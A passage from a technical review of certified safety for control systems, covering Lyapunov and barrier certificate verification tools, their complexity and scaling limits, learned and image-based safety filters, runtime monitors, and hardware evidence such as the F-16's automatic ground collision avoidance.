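For a nonlinear machine, checking V at the corners is still enough to tell whether it is positive. V' is now a fixed combination of the machine's equations, which Hyperlyve bounds with straight lines, splitting the region where necessary, much as α,β-CROWN does. But V no longer adds to the error, and the neighbourhood left out around the target can be as small as 0.000001, whereas the other tools in the comparison left out neighbourhoods with a radius between about 0.0001 and 0.1.

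To find the regions, Hyperlyve starts in one and crosses each of its sides in turn, switching the neurons whose boundary it crosses. Each further layer divides every region independently of the others, so many processors can share the work. Hyperlyve listed the 6.4 million regions of a network with eight inputs in under 16 minutes. The abstract's figure of over 150 times faster than competing tools comes from a comparison with the slower of two rivals on one network. Hyperlyve was 44 times faster than the other rival on that network and slightly slower on two small ones.

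The table shows how long it took to check valid Lyapunov functions, with a limit of one hour. The last column includes the time Hyperlyve needed to train V.

| System | State variables | Regions | Hyperlyve, check only | α,β-CROWN, check only | Hyperlyve, training and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, neural controller | 2 | 37 | 6.5 s | 14.7 s | 11 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 10,868 | 11.7 s | 32.7 s | 43 s |
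| Robot arm, neural controller | 4 | 3,010 | 143 s | over 1 hour | 3,194 s |
| Epidemic model | 6 | 256 | 3.4 s | 21.8 s | 8.3 s |
| Epidemic model | 10 | 107 | 3.3 s | over 1 hour | 77 s |

α,β-CROWN also ran out of time on the epidemic models with seven, eight and nine states, although it had a GPU and Hyperlyve ran on an ordinary 64-core processor. Among invalid functions, the gap was widest for an arm function with a single violating region left. α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes to find a violation, and Hyperlyve took 13 seconds, which matters when training relies on such counterexamples.

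The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty here, because the epidemic model has quadratic equations and no controller, whereas the arm's controller has 256 neurons. The comparison also favours Hyperlyve, because every V in it is a ReLU network that Hyperlyve had trained. On other tasks its lead was smaller or absent. Another GPU verifier, Vibecheck, checked the Lorenz function in 8.4 seconds. Fossil, which trains polynomial functions and checks them with dReal, was faster than Hyperlyve from start to finish on the epidemic models with three and four states.

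### Which kind of stability does Hyperlyve prove?

Yarbrough and colleagues define a "weak Lyapunov function", which only has to satisfy V' ≤ 0. This is enough for invariance but not for convergence. For example, the cart swings back and forth forever under u = -x1, yet x1² + x2² still meets the definition.

Their test is stricter than the definition because it requires V' < 0 inside every region, so V' can be zero only on the boundaries between regions. They argue that a path which stayed on these boundaries without approaching the target would have to turn sharp corners, which smooth equations don't allow. The argument works for two state variables but looks incomplete for three or more, because a circular path can then lie within a single flat boundary. Requiring V' ≤ -κ·V inside every region would rule out such paths, because the inequality also holds on the boundaries by continuity.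 The cart's V satisfies it with κ = ½.

A more important limit for safety is that the box is not necessarily invariant, even if V falls everywhere in it. At the corner (0.5, 1) the cart is moving right and leaves the box immediately. The largest sublevel set that fits in the box is V ≤ 0.5, which covers only an eighth of its area. Hyperlyve's test box for the system with no polynomial Lyapunov function is not invariant either. It runs from -10 to 10 in both variables, and at x1 = x2 = 10, x1 grows at a rate of 90. Yarbrough and colleagues compare the volume of such boxes with that of the regions of attraction that other tools certify, which overstates Hyperlyve's advantage. The epidemic model's box is invariant regardless of V, because its variables are infected fractions of a population, which cannot leave the range from 0 to 1.

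### What the complexity theorem means

Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking whether V is positive and checking whether V falls are both co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check, which here is a single state that breaks the condition. A co-NP-complete problem is as hard as any in co-NP, so if a method were fast on every V, P would equal NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

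For the decrease condition, the proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether a quadratic function G is zero or greater anywhere in a flat-sided region. The proof splits G into a sum of terms and makes each term the rate of change of one state variable. It then chooses a V that has slope 1 with respect to every state variable in that region. V's rate of change then equals G, so V decreases throughout the region exactly when G is negative everywhere in it.

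The theorem describes the worst case, and trained functions can be much easier to check. The network for the ten-state epidemic model has 24 neurons, which can be on or off in 16.8 million combinations, but it has only 107 regions. Some practical cases are still hard, such as the robot arm.

### Smooth networks with limited curvature

Hyperlyve makes V piecewise linear. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, July 2026) keeps V smooth but limits how sharply it can bend. It builds V and the controller from layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, and derives limits on V's second and third derivatives from the weights.

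These limits give better bounds on a box. Let m be its midpoint and r the distance from there to a corner. If F has a Lipschitz constant K and its second derivatives are limited by H, then everywhere in the box

F ≥ F(m) - K·r
F ≥ F(m) - (largest drop due to the slopes at m) - ½·H·r²

Halving the width of a box halves the last term of the first bound and quarters the last term of the second. With a bound that uses third derivatives, the last term falls to an eighth. The worst-case number of boxes needed to reach an accuracy of δ with n state variables therefore grows like (1/δ)^n with the first bound and (1/δ)^(n/2) with the second. For four variables and δ = 0.001, that is a trillion boxes compared with a million, ignoring constant factors.

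The next table gives their times for proving that V falls despite disturbances of limited size, using the smallest networks they tested.

| System | State variables | dReal | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 989 s, or over 1 hour | 0.7 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | over 4 hours | 13 s |
| Drone | 6 | over 6 hours | 8.4 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 hours | 9.5 hours |

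α,β-CROWN took 4.4 seconds for the pendulum but failed on every other system in this test, with invalid numbers or an internal error. The cause may lie in these particular formulas, since Yang and colleagues used the same tool successfully on a discrete-time model of a six-variable drone.

For the pendulum, the certified region covers 72 to 75% of the box, compared with 29% for an earlier neural method. The hole around the target has a radius of 0.3, which corresponds to an angle of about 17 degrees, so Wei and colleagues prove only that the pendulum ends up near the upright position, a property called ultimate boundedness. A persistent disturbance would prevent exact convergence anyway.

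Their program also reports success once it has narrowed the minimum to within δ, even though the minimum may still be slightly negative. V' can then exceed its limit by up to δ. Unlike dReal's tolerance, which causes false alarms, this tolerance can cause false approvals, so the required rate of decrease has to be larger than δ.

### Can the verifier be trusted?

Anyone can check a reported violation by putting the state into the formulas. A reported success is harder to check, because Hyperlyve returns a list of counterexamples, and the list can be empty either because V is valid or because the program missed a region.

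Yang and colleagues found such an error in another group's code for the vertical take-off aircraft. The program was meant to skip only states where all six variables were below 0.1 in absolute value, but it skipped every state where any of them was. This left out about 47% of the box, including every state a path crosses just before reaching the target. After the group corrected the mistake, the program could no longer train a controller for this aircraft. Yang and colleagues used the same reduced region in their timing comparison to keep it fair.

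A theorem about a checking method does not cover a program that works differently. *Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on networks with one hidden layer, describes its method as "sound and complete". But the program searched for the highest V' in each region with an optimiser that is guaranteed to find it only as the number of samples goes to infinity. The November version replaced this optimiser with bounds that hold for the whole region. It still skips any region too thin to contain a ball of a certain minimum size, so it would miss a violation there.

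Rounding is another source of error. In single precision, which is common on GPUs, a number close to 1 can be off by about 0.00000006. If a network uses such numbers to compute V', then within about 0.00025 of the target this error exceeds the rate at which the cart's V decreases. Further out, the engineer can solve the problem by adding a margin, for example by asking for a proof that V' is below -0.0001 instead of below zero. A stricter method rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the result holds despite rounding.

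A verifier could also write out its proof for a separate program to check. For the small function above, the proof would consist of two ranges and the straight lines used on each. Using exact fractions, the checker would confirm that the ranges cover everything from 0.1 to 1.2, that each line lies on the correct side of its curve, and that both final bounds are positive. A proof for a real controller might list millions of boxes, but the checker would not have to search for anything. It could be a short program, far easier to inspect than a verifier.

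## What can be done when a system has too many dimensions to check exactly?

Even a reliable verifier may take too long to be useful on a large system. The largest system that Wei and colleagues verified, a robot arm with eight state variables, took 9.5 hours. A humanoid robot with 33 joints has 78 state variables: a position and a velocity for each joint and for each of the six ways its body can move through space.

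### How the work grows

A grid with 100 points per state variable has 10¹² points for a system with six variables and 10²⁴ for a drone in full three-dimensional flight, which has twelve. A computer checking a billion points per second would take 17 minutes to check the first grid and 32 million years to check the second.

Sum-of-squares programming grows more slowly, but it also reaches a limit. If V has degree four and the machine's equations have degree three, V' has degree six. The test then needs a matrix with one row for every product of up to three state variables, which for n variables makes

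(n + 1)·(n + 2)·(n + 3) / 6 rows

The matrix has 10 rows for two variables, 1,771 for 20 and 176,851 for 100. With 100 variables, it has 31 billion entries and takes up about 250 gigabytes before the solver starts.

These figures assume that the method ignores the system's structure. Fifty identical carts that do not affect each other have 100 state variables, but the sum of their individual Lyapunov functions is a Lyapunov function for the whole system, so checking one cart is enough. Solving a matrix equation shows whether a linear system is stable, even with hundreds of variables. Hyperlyve checked an epidemic model with ten state variables far faster than a robot arm with four.

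A larger region is also harder to check. Close to the target, the proof can rely mostly on the linear approximation. Further out, a verifier has to split the region into boxes. With twelve variables, doubling the region's width in every direction multiplies the number of boxes of a given size by 4,096. Since checking V is co-NP-complete, probably no method is fast on every system. Methods for large systems either exploit the system's structure or give up part of the proof.

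### SCORE

Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, give up certainty. They take a candidate V and look at the states between two of its sublevel sets, a small inner one that a separate local calculation must certify and the outer one they want to certify. If the highest value of V' between them is negative, the outer set is invariant. SCORE estimates this highest value from samples:

1. Start many points at random and let each one climb the slope of V', with some random noise at each step so that it does not get stuck on a minor peak.
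2. Divide the final values of V' into blocks and keep only the highest value in each block.
3. Fit an extreme-value distribution to these block maxima. Such distributions describe the largest of many random values, much as the bell curve describes averages.
4. Calculate the upper end of the fitted distribution, and repeat the fit on resampled data to get an upper confidence bound for it.
5. Accept the region if this bound is negative and the fitted distribution passes a goodness-of-fit test.

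A search over levels then finds the largest region that passes. Rejecting a region is usually quick, because a single state with a positive V' is enough to rule it out.

Zanotta and colleagues compared SCORE with exact methods on systems of increasing size, with a limit of ten minutes per task.

| Type of V | Check | Most state variables |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Zubov's equation | SMT solver | 2 |
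| Input-convex network | SMT solver | 2 |
| Shallow neural network | SMT solver | 10 |
| Polynomial | Sum of squares | 20 |
| Quadratic form in chosen basis functions | SCORE | 500 |

The test systems were linear, so a laptop can check the stability of the largest one in about a second by computing the eigenvalues of a 500-by-500 matrix. The result shows that the sampling can run at this size, but it provides little evidence about nonlinear systems, where engineers would need such a method.

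The only nonlinear test uses the van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, which has two state variables and a known region of attraction. Sum-of-squares programming certified 95% of that region. With the same polynomial V, SCORE certified 83% at a confidence level of 99%, and with its own simpler V it certified 37%. Most of the loss therefore came from the choice of V, and finding a good V for a large nonlinear system is still an open problem.

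For the 500-variable system, the stated confidence is 99.99%, but this assumes that the samples have settled into their long-run distribution. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that a finite run cannot confirm this in general, and call the result a conditional certificate. In 500 dimensions, a ball half as wide as the region contains about one part in 10¹⁵⁰ of its volume, so a random starting point will practically never land near a small violation. SCORE therefore finds one only if the slope of V' leads a sample to it, and the goodness-of-fit test cannot detect a peak that no sample reached.

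The fit also becomes fragile as the number of dimensions grows. The upper end of the distribution is μ - σ/ξ, where μ is its location, σ its scale and ξ its shape. For an ordinary rounded peak, the theory gives ξ = -2/N with N state variables. With N = 500, ξ is -0.004 and the upper end lies 250σ above μ. If the fit gave -0.008, the estimate would be 125σ above μ. With 1,000 blocks, the typical error in a fitted ξ is about 0.02, five times the magnitude of the true value.

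Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable where the stakes are limited, as with a robot vacuum cleaner, and warn that a statistical assessment can miss rare, extreme events. A wrong acceptance by SCORE would also persist, since V' would be positive in the same part of the region on every run.

### Certificates assembled from subsystems

If a large system consists of many weakly connected parts, engineers can prove each part safe and then show that the connections do not invalidate the proofs. For example, suppose each cart in a row has its own track and backup controller, and each metre that a neighbour is from its own centre adds k metres per second squared to the cart's acceleration. While both neighbours are in their certified regions, they are at most 0.5 metres from their centres, so their combined effect is at most k metres per second squared. Each cart's proof holds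 for any disturbance below 0.207 metres per second squared. If k is less than 0.207, no cart can be the first to leave its region, so all of them stay inside, however many carts there are.

A very long row of carts becomes unstable only when k exceeds 0.5, so the proof is conservative and excludes many connections that would leave the row stable.

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, train controllers and certificates of this kind for teams of robots and platoons of vehicles. The conditions on each member's own Lyapunov and barrier functions involve only its current neighbours, which can change as the group moves. Systems with the same local structure can reuse the controllers and certificates. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) gives conditions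 under which engineers can add a separately verified group to a verified network without checking the whole network again. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) extends the reuse of certificates to networks with delays.

These methods give proofs for the whole network, provided that the models of the parts and their connections are correct. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that such precise knowledge is often unavailable. Platoons also suit the approach unusually well because their members are similar and affect each other weakly. A humanoid robot suits it less well because swinging one arm pushes against the whole body.

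### Certificates on a reduced model

A robot's full equations matter less if a low-level controller makes its joints follow speed commands. Engineers can then prove safety for a reduced model that follows every command exactly, and allow for tracking error, the difference between commanded and actual motion.

For the cart, the reduced model contains only the position and treats the speed v as the command. Near the right-hand end of the track, h = 1 - x1 is the remaining distance, and the filter permits v ≤ α·h. The real cart moves at v + e, where e is the tracking error. If the low-level controller shrinks the error at a relative rate of at least λ, then

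h' ≥ -α·h - |e|
|e|' ≤ -λ·|e|

The two can be combined in H = (λ - α)·h - |e|. Substituting the inequalities gives H' ≥ -α·H, which is the barrier condition again. If H starts at zero or above, it stays there, so h is never negative when λ is greater than α. This means the tracking error has to shrink faster than the filter lets the machine approach the edge, and the machine has to start in the smaller set where H is not negative. Ames, Moeller and colleagues (2026) derive a general version of this result in *Safety of Layered Control Systems via Control Barrier Morphisms*.

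With α = 2 and λ = 10, a cart 0.1 metres from the end of the track may move up to 0.8 metres per second faster than commanded. Correcting that error at the assumed rate would require braking at 10 metres per second squared, but the cart's motor can deliver only 1.5. The reduced model doesn't include the motor's limit, so the proof applies to the real cart only if the low-level controller can correct errors at the assumed rate.

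*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a reduced model for a humanoid with 33 joints. A filter corrects the joint speeds 2,000 times a second to respect joint limits and avoid collisions. It adds a margin for tracking error, as in input-to-state safety. A second program then calculates motor torques that follow the corrected speeds and keep the feet from slipping.

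In simulation, Lee and colleagues made the robot 20% heavier than the controller's model and commanded its hands to move in circles that passed through its torso. A barrier filter without the margin still allowed about half of the collisions. With the largest margin, no collisions occurred for α up to 30, but from 35 upwards the commands became jerky and collisions returned. The filter also ran on the real robot, which weighed 6 kilograms more than its model, and kept the robot's hands within their permitted reach while the robot balanced on one leg.

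The proof guarantees that the reduced model stays in a slightly enlarged safe region if the tracking error is bounded, but Lee and colleagues assume a bound without deriving one. They start with very cautious settings and relax them until the robot performs well enough, an approach also recommended in *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (2024). The barrier functions do not cover falling over, which is left to the second program.

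In *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026) calculate the safety margin instead of tuning it. They design a barrier for a double integrator and transfer it to a drone by subtracting a margin that grows with the mismatch between the two models. The equation for the margin has only one variable, however many the drone model has. But the method needs a function that measures the mismatch and provably shrinks over time, and finding one is hard in general.

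### Learned reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives the largest possible safe region, but its grid limits it to about six state variables. A neural network can take the place of the grid. In discrete time, the exact safety value S satisfies

S(x) = min( l(x), highest S(next state) over all commands )

where l is negative exactly where the machine is breaking a constraint. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network until the two sides roughly agree at the states it has visited. Nothing guarantees that they agree elsewhere, so the network may rate an unsafe state as safe.

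*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) measured such errors by comparing the network with an exact grid solution for a simulated car with three state variables that had to avoid a round obstacle. The network wrongly rated 1.1% of all states as safe, about 5% of the unsafe ones. The learned controller avoided the obstacle from 246 of 250 starting states where the exact controller avoids it. The network is accurate here, but this comparison requires a system small enough to solve exactly, so the error rate for a robot with 20 state variables would be unknown.

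### When the state is a camera image

A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, and nobody can write equations for how they change. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use a world model, a network that compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, called the latent, and predicts how the latent changes with each command. A classifier trained on labelled images detects failures, and a second network learns the safety value from the world model's predictions.

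For the simulated car, this filter did about as well as the one that received the true state. It wrongly rated 0.3% of states as safe and avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states. The method can also handle constraints that have no formula. On a real robot arm steered by a person, it was used to avoid spilling sweets from an open bag. In simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over, and the filter reduced the failure rate from 36% to 20% over 50 runs. Even a perfect solution would ensure safety only according to the world model, which may discard important information or predict wrongly.

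In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) prove that discarding information can make a certificate impossible. Their example is a cart balancing a pole, with a compressed state, or latent, that keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it changes. The latent model can be exact because the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position. In two simulated runs with identical latents, the carts left the track at opposite ends, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9. No monitor that receives only the latent and the commands can tell these runs apart. If the discarded part of the state stays bounded, a certificate can carry over to the real machine with two margins, one for prediction errors and one for how much safety varies among states with the same latent. For trained networks, Mootz and colleagues could only estimate these margins from samples.

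A statistical guarantee can also conceal a type of hazard that the filter misses. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, steer a ball through a maze with a block that appears only in the camera image. Their filter gives each proposed action a danger score and brakes if the score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold by conformal calibration, at the 11th-lowest score among 598 hazardous actions not used in training. A new hazard drawn in the same way then has at most a 2% chance of passing. They tested three sources for the latent.

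| Source of the latent | Hazards accepted | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate network trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters match the 2% bound to within sampling error. But the world model's latent leaves out the block, so its filter accepts 15% of the hazards that the block causes. This doesn't show in the average because other hazards are more common. The filter that uses the separate network accepts far fewer of the block's hazards, and the ball reaches as many goals with it as without a filter. However, the bound applies only to random actions like those in the data, not to actions that a planner chooses.

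Wrong predictions are a problem even if the latent keeps all the relevant information. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car on a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. One earlier filter detects unfamiliar situations by measuring disagreement among several networks, but the networks all made the same wrong prediction and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent with the one computed from the next image. Their filter uses the worst safety value within a radius that grows with recent prediction errors. In 480 runs on a real robot arm that threw a tomato into a bin, this filter prevented many more failures than the other filters tested when the images arrived late.

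Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings used on the real arm, the fraction of steps in which this happens may be as high as 0.45 plus 17 divided by the number of steps, and this limit holds with a probability of only 75%. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

To verify a controller that uses images, researchers can keep the physical state in the proof and replace the camera with a network that generates an image for each state. A verifier can then follow the loop from state to image to command to next state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) finds that a wide range of states produces a wide range of images, which makes the bounds on the command loose. The verifier therefore has to split the state space into small cells, and the number of cells again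 grows quickly with the number of state variables. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also lets conditions such as lighting vary within fixed limits. The proof covers every image the network can generate within those limits, but a real camera may produce images the network cannot generate, for example when there is dirt on the lens.

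## How do certified controllers behave on real machines?

Most evidence for certified controllers comes from simulations, in which experimenters choose the equations that determine how the machine behaves. Trials on hardware are fewer and mostly small. The system with the longest record in real-world use is the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which protects human pilots and does not use a Lyapunov function.

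### The F-16's automatic recoveries

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the turn became a dive and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As it passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, the instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student to recover. Around the time of the third call, the aircraft's automatic recovery system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

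The system predicts the aircraft's trajectory. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it with Lockheed Martin, it uses GPS and a digital terrain database to scan the ground around the aircraft's current and projected position. It starts a recovery at the last instant that still avoids a collision. It resembles the filters that simulate a recovery, with a fixed manoeuvre as the backup controller. Its record is therefore evidence for automatic intervention in general, but not for Lyapunov certificates.

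Acting late is also the main protection against needless interventions. At the student's average rate of descent, the developers' limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment corresponds to more than 1,300 feet of altitude. Defence Blog reports that pilots can also override the system, and Asia Times reports that it returns control once the aircraft is at a safe altitude. However, a pilot who misjudges the situation can cancel a recovery that would have saved the aircraft.

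Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, reports that the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 recoveries without a failure in 103 test flights, which ended in 2010. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s carried the software. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It also attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. The rescues are strong evidence that the system works in service, but they don't give a success rate because the count leaves out needless recoveries and any crashes the system failed to prevent.

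### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to fly experimental controllers, including learned ones. MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, an article on a commercial aviation blog, counts more than 60 flights between December 2022 and early 2026. In September 2023, a learned controller fought a mock dogfight against a human-piloted F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The missile that the controller evaded in 2026 was simulated, despite the article's title.

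Safety pilots were on board, and MiGFlug writes that they never had to use the switch that disengages the AI. This is weak evidence about run-time monitoring because it doesn't show how often automatic limits corrected or disconnected the learned controller. Safety pilots also judge danger by experience, so the fact that they didn't use the switch proves nothing about a certified region.

### A verified filter on a small racing car

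RoboRacer is a self-driving car a tenth of normal size. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, trained a network V to approximate the safety value from reachability analysis, with V at or below zero in safe states. The state consists of the car's sideways distance from its path, its heading error, and the free room on its left and on its right. A mixed-integer verifier then proved that, for every state in the certified region, the car is inside its corridor and will still be in the region after one step under the backup controller.

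The region contains about 62% of the states from which the backup controller stays safe in the model. An earlier training method produced no verified region for this car within the 150-minute limit.

On the car, the certificate works as a switch that tests the predicted next state. The backup controller steers towards the middle of the corridor.

Clement and colleagues first tested the filter in a physics simulator, where the steering responded 0.11 seconds late. To allow for the delay, the filter predicted where the previous command would take the car and applied its test at that state. If the predicted state lay outside the certified region, the car braked. The simulator also added errors to the car's perceived heading and corridor, and the filter used these values without a margin for error. Each controller drove five simulated runs with randomly placed obstacles.

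| Controller, in simulation | Runs with a collision | Intervention rate | Average smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path-following | 5 of 5 | 0% | -0.07 m |
| Backup controller alone | 4 of 5 | 100% | -0.04 m |
| Path-following with the filter | 0 of 5 | 58% | 0.68 m |

The backup controller had four collisions even though the verifier had proved that it keeps the car safe. The proof holds only if the car starts inside the certified region and the corridor's width stays constant. On a track with obstacles, the free space shrinks whenever a new obstacle comes into view, which can suddenly put the car outside the region.

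The filtered car avoided collisions with the same backup controller, so something else must have helped. It could follow a planned path around the obstacles and could also brake, though the verified model does not include braking. The five collision-free runs therefore test the whole system, not the certificate alone. Clement and colleagues do not report a run with path-following and emergency braking but no certificate, which would have separated the certificate's effect from that of the other components.

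In the physical trial, the car drove a track it had not driven before, once without obstacles and once with six. Nothing failed in either run. The car passed all six obstacles, and the filter overrode some of its steering commands. Neither of the other controllers drove the real track, so nobody can tell whether the rejected commands would have caused a collision. The proof also assumes that the learned model of the car under its backup controller is exact. Clement and colleagues note that an extra margin in the verification could absorb errors in that model, but they did not add one.

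### A humanoid with a larger and a smaller margin

There is a real-hardware comparison for Lee and colleagues' humanoid. In their simulations with an overweight robot, barrier conditions on the accelerations did no better than ordinary ones on the joint speeds, and only an added margin for tracking error prevented all collisions.

On the real robot, Lee and colleagues compared two sizes of this margin, which is inversely proportional to a setting ε. A person remotely steered the robot's hands to move paper cups past a box, and repeatedly commanded the right hand towards the box.

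| Setting, on the real robot | Relative margin | Approaches | Entries into the forbidden zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 30 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| ε = 50 | 60% | 3 | 3, by up to 8 cm |

The forbidden zone is a sphere larger than the box, so the hand could enter it without hitting the box. Still, when the margin was cut by 40%, the filter went from working every time to failing every time, although the real robot was only 6% heavier than its model. Seven approaches by a human operator, none exactly alike, aren't enough to locate the threshold between the two settings, and nobody could have calculated it beforehand without a derived bound on the tracking error. The safe setting came from trial and error, as did the look-ahead of the delivery robot with several backup controllers.

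### Can a running machine test its own error margin?

A monitor on the machine can compare each of the model's predictions with what happens next. Without noise, a single step on which V fails to fall as required would refute the certificate. But noise sometimes makes V rise by chance, so the monitor has to collect evidence over many steps. Ordinary statistical tests assume a single check after a number of observations fixed in advance, but a monitor checks at every step, and each check adds another chance of a false result.

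*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses a test that remains valid however often the monitor checks it. Their barrier filter works in discrete time and keeps the predicted value of h above its usual limit by a margin c. After each step, the monitor calculates how far the observed h fell short of the prediction. If this shortfall is at most c, the margin was large enough for that step.

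The filter starts with a large margin that the designer knows to be safe, and the test looks for evidence that a smaller one would do. It tries to refute the hypothesis that the smaller margin is inadequate, meaning that at every step the shortfall exceeds it with a probability of at least 10%. The evidence E starts at 1 and changes after each step:

shortfall within the margin: multiply E by 1.05
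shortfall above the margin: multiply E by 0.55

If the probability of exceeding the margin is exactly 10%, the average factor is

0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

and if the probability is higher, the average is below 1. E therefore behaves like the money of a gambler in a game that does not favour him. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long he plays. So the monitor can check E after every step and accept the smaller margin as soon as E reaches 20. The chance that it ever accepts a margin that has been inadequate all along is at most 5%.

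62 clean steps in a row are enough, since 1.05^62 is about 20.6. One step above the margin cancels the evidence from about 12 clean ones. The monitor can test many candidate margins on the same data without raising the 5%, because evidence for a small margin is also evidence for every larger one.

The filter can therefore be relaxed when the evidence is high, but low evidence is not a sign of danger. Acceptance shows only that the margin was adequate at some step during the test, so Trakas and colleagues add a limit on how much the risk can have grown since then. This limit depends on how far the present state and command are from those in the test and on how fast the disturbances can change. If the possible growth is too large, the filter returns to the large margin. The designer has to know the constants in this limit and the safe starting margin, so the method reduces caution but still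 relies on assumptions about the model's error.

The method was tested only in simulation, on a robot driving through a maze. In one setting, the average margin was 48% smaller than the safe starting margin, and the trip took 51.3 seconds instead of 54.4. The estimated risk did not exceed the chosen limit at any step in any of 200 runs. Adaptive conformal inference, a common alternative that controls only the average frequency of errors, exceeded the limit at some point in 99.5% of runs.

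But the limit was a 30% chance per step of breaking the barrier condition. Breaking it does not necessarily cause a collision, since h can fall too fast and still be positive. Even so, the resulting bound on the probability of leaving the safe region reaches 100% within five steps of the earliest possible acceptance. A useful guarantee for a whole trip would need a much lower limit, which takes more data to test.

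### Failures that such tests find too late

Two other methods from October 2026 take the opposite approach and raise an alarm when the evidence against a certificate becomes strong. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) work with certificates for random systems, where V has to fall only on average. In one simulated test, they weakened a controller's feedback and ran three versions of their monitor 50 times each.

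| Loss of feedback, in simulation | Runs with an alarm | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 of 50 with every monitor | 1,349 to 2,264 observations |
| 5% | 12 to 19 of 50 | No median, since most runs had no alarm |

For the cart's monitor, which checks every 10 ms, the delays in the first row would be 13 to 23 seconds, but the motor can drive the cart from rest at the centre to the end of the permitted track in about 1.2 seconds. Smaller faults take longer to detect because the number of observations needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the average drift. The 5% loss causes a quarter of the drift of the 20% loss, so it would need about 16 times as many observations.

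Monitors can miss faults that appear only in part of the state space. In a simulated building with an 8% heating loss, the certificate's condition failed at about a quarter of the observations but held on average. Two of the three monitors never raised an alarm in 50 runs. The third, which gives more weight to earlier observations from nearby states, detected the fault in every run, after a median of 3,043 observations.

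In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that their monitor tests the barrier condition and does not predict danger. A certificate for a random system permits some probability of failure, so a machine can drift towards unsafe states by chance while still satisfying the condition the monitor tests. The statistical guarantee limits false alarms but not missed faults. Lowering the alarm threshold early in a run can catch faults sooner, but Cao and colleagues show that the original limit on false alarms then no longer holds.

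These tests suit slow changes such as wear, where an alarm after 20 seconds still leaves time to stop using a certificate. Handling a sudden fault near the edge of the safe region requires a margin set in advance.

### What certification asks for

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish four activities that people often confuse. Verification checks that a system meets its requirements, and validation checks that it meets its users' needs. Model validation evaluates how well a model represents reality. Certification determines whether a system meets the standards for its class. A Lyapunov proof is part of verification, so the other three still have to be done.

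Hobbs and colleagues see run-time monitors as a near-term way to certify autonomous controllers, because a monitored primary controller does not have to meet traditional safety standards that may not suit it. But if the monitor and the backup controller are the only protection against the primary controller's errors, they must meet commercial aviation's one-in-a-billion standard instead.

Trials alone cannot prove that a controller is safe, because even n independent trials without a failure leave a nonzero failure rate plausible. At 95% confidence, the highest such rate p satisfies (1 - p)^n = 0.05.

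| Trials without a failure | Setting | Number | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 test recoveries | Physical | 1,670 | 0.18% |
| X-62A flights without use of the manual switch | Physical | 60 | 5% |
| RoboRacer runs with the filter | Simulation | 5 | 45% |
| Humanoid approaches at ε = 30 | Physical | 4 | 53% |
| RoboRacer run with obstacles | Physical | 1 | 95% |

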